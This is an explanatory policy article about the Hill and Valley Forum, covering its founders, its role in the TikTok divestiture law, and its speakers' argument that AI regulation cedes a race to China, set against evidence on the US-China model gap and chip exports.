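# The Hill and Valley Forum: its founders and its view of AI as a race with China

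## The founders, the first dinners and the campaign against TikTok

The Hill and Valley Forum brings members of Congress together with technology executives and venture capitalists, mainly at a yearly gathering in Washington. Its name refers to Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley. Its founders are Jacob Helberg, a former Google policy adviser, and two investors, Delian Asparouhov and Christian Garrett. They started with private dinners about competition with China, and the group first drew wide attention during Helberg's campaign to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell the video app TikTok. Its events have since turned towards artificial intelligence, where the usual theme is that the United States is in a race with China and must stay ahead, so it should not burden its AI companies with restrictive rules.

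The forum's mission statement commits it to less than that. In it, the forum predicts that technological leadership will decide the century's "defining geopolitical competition", says that government, industry and capital have "historically operated apart", and gives its purpose as bringing them together. The forum calls itself neutral. The statement contains no position on TikTok, chip sales or any particular AI rule, so readers have to judge what the group stands for by what its founders and guests have said and done.

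Since 2024 the gathering has included both public speeches and private conversations that outsiders cannot check. That year, Newcomer, a venture capital newsletter, reported that the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, gave the closing remarks on stage, and the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, appeared at a closed-door dinner afterwards. The 2025 dinner was strictly off the record and seated 17 Republicans and 17 Democrats, according to a TBPN Digest (2025) summary of technology talk show interviews. Asparouhov values the informal part. In another TBPN Digest (2025) summary, he points out that members of the House and Senate armed services committees are rarely in one room outside a hearing, and says that guests have sketched out some bills during the cocktail hour.

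Firms close to the founders paid for the dinners. Bloomberg's *China Hawks Dine on Seared Branzino And Lament Threat to US* (2023) named three backers of the March 2023 dinner: Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm and Asparouhov's employer; 137 Ventures, where Garrett is a partner; and a firm called Caffeine Capital. A May 2024 Washington Post article, which also ran as the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, mentioned only Founders Fund, as "a sponsor" of the forum's dinner. That wording allows for other sponsors, so the two reports are compatible, and Bloomberg's list is the better guide to 2023. Neither report gives an amount.

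Helberg is the best known of the founders. He grew up in France and worked at Google from 2016 to 2020, where he led policy for its news products. In a 2024 podcast interview with the venture firm Aleph, *Jacob Helberg on the China Doomsday Scenario*, he said he had concentrated on the narrow problem of foreign governments posing as domestic news agencies. His book *The Wires of War* (2021) expanded this into a theory of US-China relations. It argued that the two countries were already in a "gray war", a conflict short of open fighting, with a software front and a hardware front. TikTok belongs to the software front. On the hardware front, the main American weapon is export controls, government limits on selling goods abroad, which here apply mainly to advanced AI chips for China.

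According to Helberg, Kevin McCarthy, later speaker of the House, displayed the book on his wall and passed it round to fellow Republicans. McCarthy then appointed Helberg to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. From 2023 Helberg also advised Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, the data and AI contractor that Thiel co-founded. Critics called holding both roles a conflict of interest.

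Asparouhov and Garrett are investors. Asparouhov works at Founders Fund and co-founded Varda Space Industries, which manufactures materials in orbit. Garrett's firm holds stakes in the weapons maker Anduril and in SpaceX, as Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025) noted. Such companies want the Pentagon as a customer, and the first dinner was meant to help lawmakers get to know them.

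### The first dinners

The forum began in the autumn of 2022, though most short accounts date it to March 2023, when the press noticed it. That month CNBC, in NBC Chicago's *Venture Investors, U.S. Lawmakers Join Forces to Fight Tiktok & Chinese Influence*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report of a "new working group". Two days before the March dinner, The Washington Times (2023) reported that Helberg had begun building the forum the previous summer, and that Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House's select committee on China, had been impressed by its first event that autumn. The Post's account also places a dinner on Embassy Row in 2022, and TBPN Digest's *Christian Garrett on Hill and Valley's bipartisan dinner formula* (2025) counts 2025 as the forum's fourth year, which makes 2022 the first. The group's own list of past events, on the Hill & Valley Forum's *Hill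 and Valley Forum 2025* page, starts with the first public programme in 2024.

The size of the first dinner is less clear. The Post put it at about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers. The founders remember a smaller event. In the Axios interview, the original idea was four tables of ten, and Asparouhov has spoken of 30 to 40 people, 12 or 13 of them elected officials. TBPN Digest's *Jacob Helberg on Hill and Valley's 10x growth* (2025) refers to a "planned" 40-person dinner. The founders may have planned for forty and had more turn up, but that would not explain Asparouhov's figure, which is for the dinner itself.

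The second dinner took place at the Library of Congress on March 22, 2023. Helberg told The Washington Times (2023) that more than 200 people came. McCarthy was there, and the guest list included Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission, a frequent critic of TikTok. The next morning TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified before a House committee. The organisers told Bloomberg that the timing was coincidental. The date may have been, but Helberg had told The Washington Times beforehand that he would encourage lawmakers to dismiss Chew's pleas.

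Thiel spoke first. People in the room told Bloomberg that he compared TikTok to homelessness, "a really obvious problem" that the country should have solved long ago, and warned that such a problem can become an excuse for doing nothing about anything else. Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems whose venture firm has invested in OpenAI, then turned to AI. "The really scary technology is AI technology," he said, and whoever dominated it would have huge economic power in what was becoming a winner-take-all economy. The main premise of the race argument was therefore raised before the forum had held any public session on AI.

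### The case against TikTok

Helberg says he began working on the TikTok issue in 2020. By 2023 he was campaigning almost full-time. The Post reported that for more than a year he accepted every speaking engagement and television spot, flew to Washington three times a week and invited lawmakers to his home in Miami, repeating each time that TikTok "should be treated as a tool of the Chinese Communist Party". He said he had spoken to over 100 members of Congress about the app, according to The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024). At a US-China Commission hearing in February 2024, he called TikTok "likely the most extensive intelligence operation" a foreign power had ever run against the United States. TikTok had responded to a similar remark of his in 2023 by saying "there is no truth" to it.

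On April 11, 2024, Helberg and Khosla urged the Senate to pass the bill forcing a sale of TikTok (*Open Letter from Jacob Helberg and Vinod Khosla to U.S. Senators*, 2024). They also took out a full-page advertisement in The New York Times that called the app a "weapon of war" and said they had nothing to gain or lose from the bill. Their main argument compared TikTok to broadcasting. The United States has long restricted foreign ownership of its media, and they asked, in the version Newsio (2024) carried, whether readers would let North Korea or Iran own a channel that 67% of teenagers watched for almost two hours a day. Newsweek reported that Khosla separately argued that TikTok was "persuasive AI" that a foreign adversary could weaponise.

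Helberg laid out his evidence most fully in an interview with David Remnick for WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban*. He began with China's 2017 national intelligence law, which obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and, by his account, to keep that help secret. ByteDance's staff in Beijing could therefore comply with a request without telling TikTok's Los Angeles office. He then disputed Chew's testimony that American data was stored on American servers under American management, since later reporting showed that TikTok had stored data on its US-based stars in China. A former employee, Evan Turner, said that a manager in China had told him to send ByteDance workers in Beijing spreadsheets containing the names, email addresses, IP addresses and locations of hundreds of thousands of US users. As evidence of propaganda, Helberg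 cited a statistical comparison of political content on TikTok and Instagram by the Network Contagion Research Institute, a think tank. In one of its comparisons, TikTok had 16 pro-Israel posts for every 100 on Instagram, and the gap was wider for topics such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

The evidence about access is fairly strong. In a March 2024 letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2024) added that ByteDance had used private data to spy on American journalists, which is worse than careless storage. But all of this evidence concerns the company's conduct, and none of it shows that the Chinese state collected Americans' data through TikTok or ordered changes to what they saw. The content comparison is weaker, because post counts alone can't show whether differences came from what the company promoted or from what a different set of users chose to upload.

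Remnick pressed Helberg on this gap. When Helberg said one could "easily imagine" ByteDance employees secretly complying, Remnick asked whether the country should legislate on the basis of imagined scenarios. Helberg replied that the limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters also address a hypothetical threat and are meant to keep it hypothetical. That is a serious answer, and much of the dispute depends on whether one accepts it. The public record supports the law if legal compulsion and access are enough to justify it. But if Congress should first show actual harm, any proof was in classified briefings.

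Several members of Congress wanted the evidence made public. The Nation (2024) reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who opposed the bill, said that voting before the public had seen the evidence was "putting the cart before the horse". In his letter, Blumenthal, who supported the bill, asked the intelligence agencies to declassify what they had told senators.

Other critics accepted that the risk was real but thought the remedy too narrow. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), published in February, warned that focusing exclusively on one app would distract from wider weaknesses in how the United States protects information. A writer for Tech Policy Press pointed out that China could buy much of the same data from commercial brokers. In a policy note for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, Stanley (2025) complained that Congress had acted on potential threats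 without documenting a real likelihood of harm, and had not addressed the general lack of privacy rules for big technology companies. Helberg told Remnick he was open to a federal privacy law but considered it a separate debate. On free speech, he said that TikTok was "not a public square" but a newspaper, because its algorithm chooses what people see. The comparison is awkward for him because American courts strongly protect newspapers' editorial choices, so his case has to rest on who owns TikTok.

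### How the law passed

Congress had worried about TikTok well before the first dinner. *TikTok Called a ‘Potential Counterintelligence Threat,’ by Bipartisan Duo of Senators* (Sebenius, 2019) reported that Schumer and the Republican Tom Cotton had written a joint letter asking for an investigation. Donald Trump tried to force a sale by executive order in 2020, but the courts blocked it. Seven weeks before the Library of Congress dinner, the Colorado Democrat Michael Bennet quoted the Chinese intelligence law that Helberg would later quote to Remnick (Office of Senator Bennet, *Bennet Urges Apple, Google to Remove TikTok from App Stores*, 2023). The RESTRICT Act, a Senate bill of March 2023, would have let the executive branch act against foreign-controlled technology. It attracted 26 co-sponsors but stalled because critics thought it gave officials too much discretion.

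Its successor came from the House. *‘Thunder run’* (2024), a New York Times article that ran in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reconstructs the process. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, met Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a fellow Republican, in March 2023 to discuss a bill. By August they had decided to route it through Gallagher's China committee, where Raja Krishnamoorthi was the senior Democrat. In November the group, still fewer than 20 key people, brought in Justice Department officials, who explained how to word the bill to survive a First Amendment challenge. The group kept its work quiet so that TikTok's lobbyists couldn't fight the bill.

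Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill on March 5, 2024. It passed in committee 50 to 0 on March 7 and on the House floor 352 to 65 on March 13, according to The Dispatch's *How a Bipartisan Group Overcame the Odds*. The Senate might well have let the bill die, so Johnson attached it to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, with a longer deadline for selling TikTok. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it on April 24. The TikTok law gave ByteDance nine months, with a possible extension, to sell TikTok's US business or see the app banned.

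The Post credited Helberg's group with "helping draft and promote" the law. The group certainly promoted it, but its role in the drafting is harder to credit. Both detailed accounts of the drafting describe lawmakers, their aides and government lawyers at work, and The Dispatch's mentions neither Helberg nor the forum. The open letter came four weeks after the House vote, and Johnson's aid package then settled the matter in the Senate. Supporters of the bill told The Dispatch that the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the content that spread on TikTok after it, had won over reluctant members. TikTok also hurt its own case by directing users to call Congress. Some of the callers were small children, and the committee voted unanimously for the bill. One Republican consultant who wanted the bill to pass told Axios (2024) he found it "shocking" that the company had lost track of what was going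 on.

The forum can still claim some credit. Gallagher had praised its first event and attended its second, and after the signing Helberg posted photographs of himself with Gallagher, Scalise and Johnson, whom he called "heroes". Garrett goes further and says that every forum before 2025 led directly to at least one piece of legislation, but this is almost impossible to test because the dinners were off the record. The change in Silicon Valley is easier to see. In 2020 TikTok's American investors, among them the leaders of Sequoia Capital, went to Washington to protect the app. By 2024 few technology leaders would defend it, and Sequoia's new head was speaking at the forum. Helberg called this "a complete sea change". Self-interest surely explains some of it, as TikTok had by then become a serious rival to some of these leaders' businesses. This evidence suggests that the group widened support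 for a law that other people wrote and steered through Congress.

### TikTok under new owners

Helberg predicted in 2024 that the courts would dismiss any challenge to the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. He also expected a ban if TikTok was not sold, but Trump, back in office and grateful to TikTok for its part in his election, held off enforcement while his administration arranged a deal. A September 2025 order paused enforcement for another 120 days, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. ByteDance signed binding agreements with investors that December, Fortune (2025) reported, and the sale closed in January 2026.

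Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together hold 45% of the new American company. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance itself keeps just under 20%. The new company is responsible for protecting US data and moderating content, but it licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. The deal only partly achieves what the campaign wanted. American managers now control the data, but Helberg wanted ByteDance out, and it still supplies the algorithm that he had said gave TikTok "complete editorial control".

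In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that TikTok now functions independently of ByteDance and that its new owners had revised the algorithm and the security programme. On August 11 the White House lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices, as reported in The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026). Mike Masnick, a longstanding critic of the ban, objected in Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) that the security concerns had "magically melted away" once Trump's friends had a controlling stake. Masnick added that users never had to switch to a new app.

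## The 2024 forum and the argument against AI regulation

The forum held its first public event on May 1, 2024, a week after President Biden signed the TikTok law. Tickets sold out for the four hours of talks in the US Capitol. The industry speakers included Alex Karp, Vinod Khosla and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers. Senators from both parties took part, including Democrat Cory Booker and Republicans Todd Young and Lindsey Graham. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, reported that the organisers had asked none of the journalists present to moderate, so most sessions were loose conversations between politicians and rich executives.

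One session was titled "America's Readiness for an AI Pearl Harbor". The Washington Times (2024) reported beforehand that the programme listed the CIA's chief technology officer, a senior homeland security official and Senator Kyrsten Sinema, an independent. Elsewhere at the forum, Young argued that Americans would have to accept drones that make "life and death decisions" because their enemies would surely build them. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, came closest to equating the industry's interests with the country's, saying that "if America and American companies lose, that means China wins." Booker told three AI executives that their work left him "humbled and in awe". The event closed with a recorded message from Donald Trump, then running for president again, who mentioned a "very productive" meeting with Helberg about AI.

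The executives planned to lobby against AI rules they considered onerous, ask for more public spending on AI and research, and seek looser immigration limits for AI experts, according to a March 2024 New York Times article that also ran in the Las Vegas Sun. Helberg said the earlier, private gatherings had already brought results. He told The Washington Times that the National Security Council had met forum attendees that January to discuss technology for Ukraine. He also said that a defence bill had raised funding for the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, after Representative Ken Calvert held discussions about it at the forum. The connection is plausible because Calvert had an important post on the House Appropriations Committee, but Helberg is the only source for it.

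### The race argument

Helberg gave his reasons for opposing new rules a week before the event. Too much of Washington's AI debate was about containing risks, he said, when China was "competing aggressively in the area of military AI" and the United States had to avoid steps that would slow it down. He was talking about military AI. The general race argument covers commercial models as well, and Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, summarised it fairly before rejecting it. Its steps are roughly these:

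1. The country that leads in AI will have decisive economic and military power.
2. China is close behind and will not hold back.
3. Rules slow American companies enough to matter.
4. Restrictive American rules therefore help China.

Sitaraman and Pascal noticed that people who make this argument usually object to government interference but welcome large public investment in research that industry can later sell. The executives' requests in 2024 fit that description.

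Helberg applied the argument to state law in an essay for *The Republic*, the journal of the Palantir Foundation. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, says the essay supports federal preemption of state AI laws and criticises a California bill, SB 1047. Under preemption, federal law overrides state law on the same subject. This would matter a great deal for AI because, as Wu (2025) points out in *Techno-Federalism*, the states lead in regulating it and Washington does little.

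SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for safety before release. Early versions applied to models trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most expensive systems, and would have set up a state agency to enforce the rules. Pirate Wires (2024), a publication founded by Mike Solana of Founders Fund, reported that opponents objected to the bill's criminal penalties and a "kill switch" provision. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, as Pirate Wires reported that day.

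One reasonable case for preemption does not depend on China. Pirate Wires argued in 2025 that a California law on AI models would in effect bind every American developer, much as the state's emissions standards shape cars sold across the country. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who spoke at the 2024 forum, also wants Congress to take the lead (*Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*). But this argument supports a single national rule. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) objects that if Congress blocks state laws and puts nothing in their place, the companies keep their access to Washington while state legislators lose the power to act for their voters. China's AI policy is also something of a patchwork. Wu found that local governments have played a pivotal part in carrying it out and experimenting with it.

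### How much AI leadership matters, and how close China is

Few people in Washington dispute that AI matters for national power, but some who agree still want more regulation. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body that Congress had set up, warned that without action the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade. Sitaraman and Pascal agree that the country should stay at the cutting edge. They conclude that the government should build its own data centres and models and regulate the big AI companies like utilities, because dependence on a few unregulated firms is itself a security risk.

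A lead of a few months could be decisive if the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental work, gained an advantage that others could never overcome. If AI is more like electricity, a country's power will depend on how widely it uses the technology. Chinese planners seem to favour the second view. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, and Brookings describes Beijing's goal in the same way. If Chinese officials are wrong, the American lead in models is worth more than they think.

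Estimates of that lead have shrunk since the forum went public. In March 2024, experts told The New York Times that China was at least a year behind in generative AI and might be falling further back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a much smaller gap as of December 3, 2026. Raschka took the benchmark score of each major open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

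That figure grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. When Kimi's weights came out on November 4, the gap was 64 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at launch and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so by this measure Chinese developers have been catching up.

Other measures give different results, mostly in America's favour. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average gap of four months for general ability in 2026, but six to seven for cybersecurity. The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. Willison (2026), however, reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1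 Pro* an October index on which only one American model beat Kimi, by 58 points to 55.

These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released. The 2024 figure was also an expert judgement rather than a measurement, so the drop from a year to three months is less exact than it looks. The American lead in public models seems to be between three and eight months. The claim that China was close behind was weak when speakers made it at the 2024 forum, but it is much stronger now.

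It is harder to say whether China will hold back. Chinese officials and researchers are also arguing over whether they can accept safety rules while racing America. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference said the Trump administration's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very difficult for people in China who wanted guardrails. If that is right, the argument that America must race because China won't hold back makes China less likely to hold back.

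### What a safety rule would cost

The argument against regulation depends most on the claim that rules slow American companies enough to matter, but its supporters rarely estimate the size of the slowdown. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* does so by looking at California's SB 53, the law that followed SB 1047, and New York's similar RAISE Act. Both require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

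The post estimates that the testing would cost $25 million, a tenth of 1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train an upcoming frontier model. People at AI companies told the blog that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. Likely future requirements, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

Astral Codex Ten says that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and that this advantage is worth one to two years. If progress follows the logarithm of computing power, a 2% loss is worth log 1.02 ÷ log 10, or about 0.9%, of that period, which is between three and six days. The table compares those days with a lead of one year, as in 2024, and with Raschka's 93 days. It also includes two hypothetical rules that would hold back a finished model for a fixed period. SB 53 and RAISE, as Astral Codex Ten describes them, do not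 do this.

| Effect of the rule | Share of a one-year lead | Share of a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% higher training cost (3 to 6 days) | 1–2% | 3–7% |
| 30-day hold before release | 8% | 32% |
| 90-day hold before release | 25% | 97% |

Even now that the lead is smaller, the existing safety laws take up very little of it. A long mandatory hold could take up much more, and the shrinking lead makes this part of the race argument more serious than it was in 2024. The effect would depend largely on whether the hold stopped only releases or training as well. A company waiting to release one model can go on training the next, so a hold on releases would shrink the public lead once, by the length of the wait. If the hold also stopped training, the delays would add up, and losing 30 days on each of three generations of models would use up almost all of the 93-day lead.

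Astral Codex Ten concedes that rules on using AI may do more damage than rules on building it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. Small organisations might avoid AI altogether, and the harm from that is hard to measure. Since China is relying on widespread use of AI, I would expect the race argument to be strongest against rules on use, but its supporters have focused much of their effort on bills about frontier models.

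Safety rules can also protect the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they guard the parameters of unreleased models against theft, and a single theft could shrink the lead by far more than six days. The same post argues that selling advanced chips to China would do much more harm than any safety law. The forum's speakers later disagreed about such sales.

### Self-interest and the case for light rules

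Critics of the 2024 forum focused more on who was making the argument than on the arithmetic. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute and once advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, told The New York Times that the effort to slow China down went together with "minimal friction and regulation" for American companies. She worried that talk of a race would crowd out rules on harms such as job losses and disinformation. The institute's research traces the same use of the China threat back several years, to campaigns for more public money and against stronger protections.

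In the Washington Post article that the Daily Herald carried, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was blunter. He said the group warned of danger to humanity when it really wanted the government to "pump a bunch of money into their products and stay out of their way". "Doomsday-ing is good marketing," he added. He thought the money should go first to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government laboratory that evaluates AI, whose buildings had leaks and mould.

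Helberg called such criticism "unhealthy" and compared the moment to the Second World War. Companies had profited from making weapons then, he said, but "didn't the whole country benefit even more?" He has a point, since a policy can be right even if its supporters make money from it. But the comparison only defends the spending. The war is a poor precedent for leaving companies alone, because the federal government also told manufacturers what to produce and taxed their excess profits heavily.

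The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a better case for light regulation. Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, credits three decades of light regulation with $3 trillion of investment in the American internet, and expects companies to spend another $6 trillion on AI infrastructure in the next five years. He thinks the thousands of AI bills proposed across the 50 states put much of that spending at risk. He also warns of regulatory capture, where established companies welcome rules that keep out smaller rivals, and notes that some leading AI firms are asking for regulation. This worry doesn't depend on what China does, but it applies less well to laws like SB 53 that bind only the largest developers.

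Swanson is less convincing on China. He writes that the White House blocked Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and that cheap Chinese models may have nearly matched those abilities a month later. But Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. And if China has "nearly caught up", as he says, it did much of its catching up after Trump revoked the Biden AI order, when federal rules were light.

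### The draft order and the end of the Biden AI order

Biden's AI order of October 2023 set up safety reviews for the next generation of AI models. On the day of the 2024 forum, the Post reported that Helberg and his associates were preparing an order to dismantle those rules in a second Trump presidency. The Post's sources spoke anonymously about private discussions, and Helberg declined to comment. He did have access to Trump. The Revolving Door Project records a one-on-one meeting at Trump Tower in April 2024, probably the one Trump mentioned in his video. It also records donations that year of $1 million to a pro-Trump group and $844,600 to a joint fundraising committee.

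Trump revoked the Biden AI order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. In a second order that month, he cancelled remaining policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" (quoted in Power the Future, 2025). The Revolving Door Project correctly concludes that Helberg "got exactly what he wanted", but that does not mean he caused the policy change.

Trump had already promised to repeal the order on day one, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* noted before the election. Scalise had also said that Republicans would not support any meaningful AI regulation. Repeal therefore suited the party's leaders whether or not Helberg drafted anything. He may have influenced the wording of either order, but the Post reported only that he was preparing one.

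The official justification closely repeated the race argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Trump had promised the revocation before the election, so R1 cannot have been the reason for that promise.

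The push to preempt state AI laws went less smoothly. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on such laws into their budget bill, but the Senate removed it with only Thom Tillis opposed. Lux Capital, the firm of 2024 forum speaker Josh Wolfe, described the vote in a dismayed post. Later proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but experts disagree on what that phrase covers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. Meanwhile, California passed SB 53, New York followed with a similar law, and legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois considered similar bills. Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, said in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the push for preemption was like "Night of the Living Dead" because "it keeps coming back".

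## The 2025 and 2026 forums: agreement on China, dispute over chips

When the forum met again on April 30, 2025, its founders had reason to celebrate. Trump was president and had revoked Biden's AI order, and Helberg was waiting for the Senate to confirm him to a State Department post. He opened by saying, "We've made the 2021 counter-culture the 2025 mainstream culture" (Renbarger, 2025, *In Washington, Silicon Valley’s Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus*). Speakers at that forum and the next, on March 24, 2026, largely agreed that the United States was in an AI race with China. But by 2026 they disagreed about what the race required of American companies, especially whether Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, should sell them to Chinese customers.

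The forum had grown a great deal. Helberg told TBPN (2025), a talk show broadcasting from the 2025 event, that a hundred people had come to the first dinner, which supports the Post's figure. *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex* (Black, 2025) reported that more than 40 panelists appeared on stage in 2025, ten of them members of Congress. A year later, Responsible Statecraft's *Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China* reported queues down Constitution Avenue. The forum's press release, published in Weekly Voice as *The Hill & Valley Forum Announces New Slate of Speakers* (2026), claimed that no other private meeting drew as many sitting members of Congress, not even the World Economic Forum.

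| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 30 | March 24 |
| Place | Capitol Visitor Center | Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium |
| Size | 450-seat theatre, more than 40 panelists | 25 sessions |
| Theme | Rebuilding industrial power in the AI era | Turning America's record of innovation into leadership for the next 250 years |
| Speakers from government | Mike Johnson, Doug Burgum, Mike Rounds, Jack Reed | Mike Johnson, Rick Scott, Jim Banks |
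| Speakers from business | Jensen Huang, Alex Karp, Joshua Kushner, Kevin Weil, Vinod Khosla | Jamie Dimon, Shyam Sankar, Keith Rabois, Trae Stephens |

### DeepSeek, factories and immigration in 2025

David Friedberg, an investor and podcast host, told TBPN that the 2025 panels had different titles but all came back to the same themes of American leadership, American strength and "China bad". The release of DeepSeek's R1 model that January had shaken American investors. Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital has backed OpenAI, asked the audience to treat the moment as "an absolute crisis" even though the United States was in first place. If China won, he said, it would have the ultimate tool for spreading its values and narratives. His argument about chatbots was much the same as the one Helberg had made against TikTok.

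Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said he did not want "the best open weights model to be a Chinese model". The best such model may become the default in countries that cannot train their own, and by December 2026 the best one was Chinese. Renbarger reported that leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic, another large AI developer, supported much of the America-first vision, although it no longer included even token mentions of the safety concerns that both companies had once put first.

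Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, talked about manufacturing, which suited the day's theme. The Hill & Valley Forum summarises his subject as "AI factories", data centres that turn electricity into computation. He expected them to create jobs in technology and the skilled trades. According to The Washington Times (2025), Nvidia had announced that month that it would build AI supercomputers entirely in the United States, at sites in Arizona and Texas. One investor told TBPN that Huang had a "really good plan" for ending reliance on China.

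Several speakers wanted more immigration, which put them at odds with the Trump administration, though most avoided saying so (Confino, 2025, *Inside Washington’s tech summit, Silicon Valley’s elite gently make the case*). Vinod Khosla called too little immigration one of the biggest risks to the American lead and wanted the government to "woo" people with doctorates in maths, physics or AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the country would win if it could keep the brightest minds. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital hoped for a "brain drain" from China, which would hurt China as well as help the United States.

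Qasar Younis, whose company Applied Intuition makes autonomous vehicles for the military and other customers, worried about Chinese spies but wanted rules aimed at that risk rather than at all foreigners. At the time, the administration was stripping international students of their legal status. Only Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, is on record as criticising it from the stage, saying threats over immigration would "cut down on our talent". If talent matters as much as Khosla thinks, the race argument counts against some of the administration's policies.

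### What the 2026 speakers agreed on

*Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports that China came up in nearly every session of the 2026 forum. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said that China's government "wants to destroy our way of life". Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called the race "a moral fight". Keith Rabois of Khosla Ventures said his firm would not consider investing in China because whoever did best at AI would "dominate the economic future of the globe".

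These speakers all wanted to win, but Scott described the goal as national survival and Rabois as economic dominance. If the goal is economic, selling chips to a Chinese company could count as a small American victory, as most exports would, but the same sale helps arm a rival if the goal is military. Banks took the military view at a Hudson Institute event, where he said that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons and technologies" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

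### The dispute over selling chips

The forum's organisers had been quick to condemn other business with China. In 2025 the venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the Chinese startup behind Manus, an AI agent. Asparouhov told reporters that this made Benchmark look more like the Chinese Communist Party, and said its partner Bill Gurley would be welcome at the forum if he changed his mind. Nvidia got gentler treatment. Speakers at the 2026 conference complained about American technology reaching China but did not name Nvidia, which had just won permission to send it there. Munis called the company "the unnamed culprit" of the conference. One likely reason for the speakers' silence is that the permission came from the Trump administration, which many attendees wanted to keep on their side.

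The permission covered the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its most advanced. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule let officials decide case by case whether to license sales of such chips to China, instead of presuming they would refuse. By May 11 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two had asked to sell, according to a House committee report covered in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Approvals do not always lead to sales, and Nvidia says its shipments were limited.

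Smugglers supplied others. The week before the 2026 forum, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

In his keynote, Mike Johnson asked companies to "keep American technology American". He wanted them to keep data centres and chips out of rivals' hands and to accept "some minor constraints, relative to competitors in foreign countries". At the 2024 forum he had said that if American companies lose, China wins. Chip sales don't fit that claim, because Nvidia and its Chinese customers can both gain from the same deal. In the later keynote, Johnson acknowledged that an American company's interests may differ from the country's.

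### How the GAIN AI Act would work

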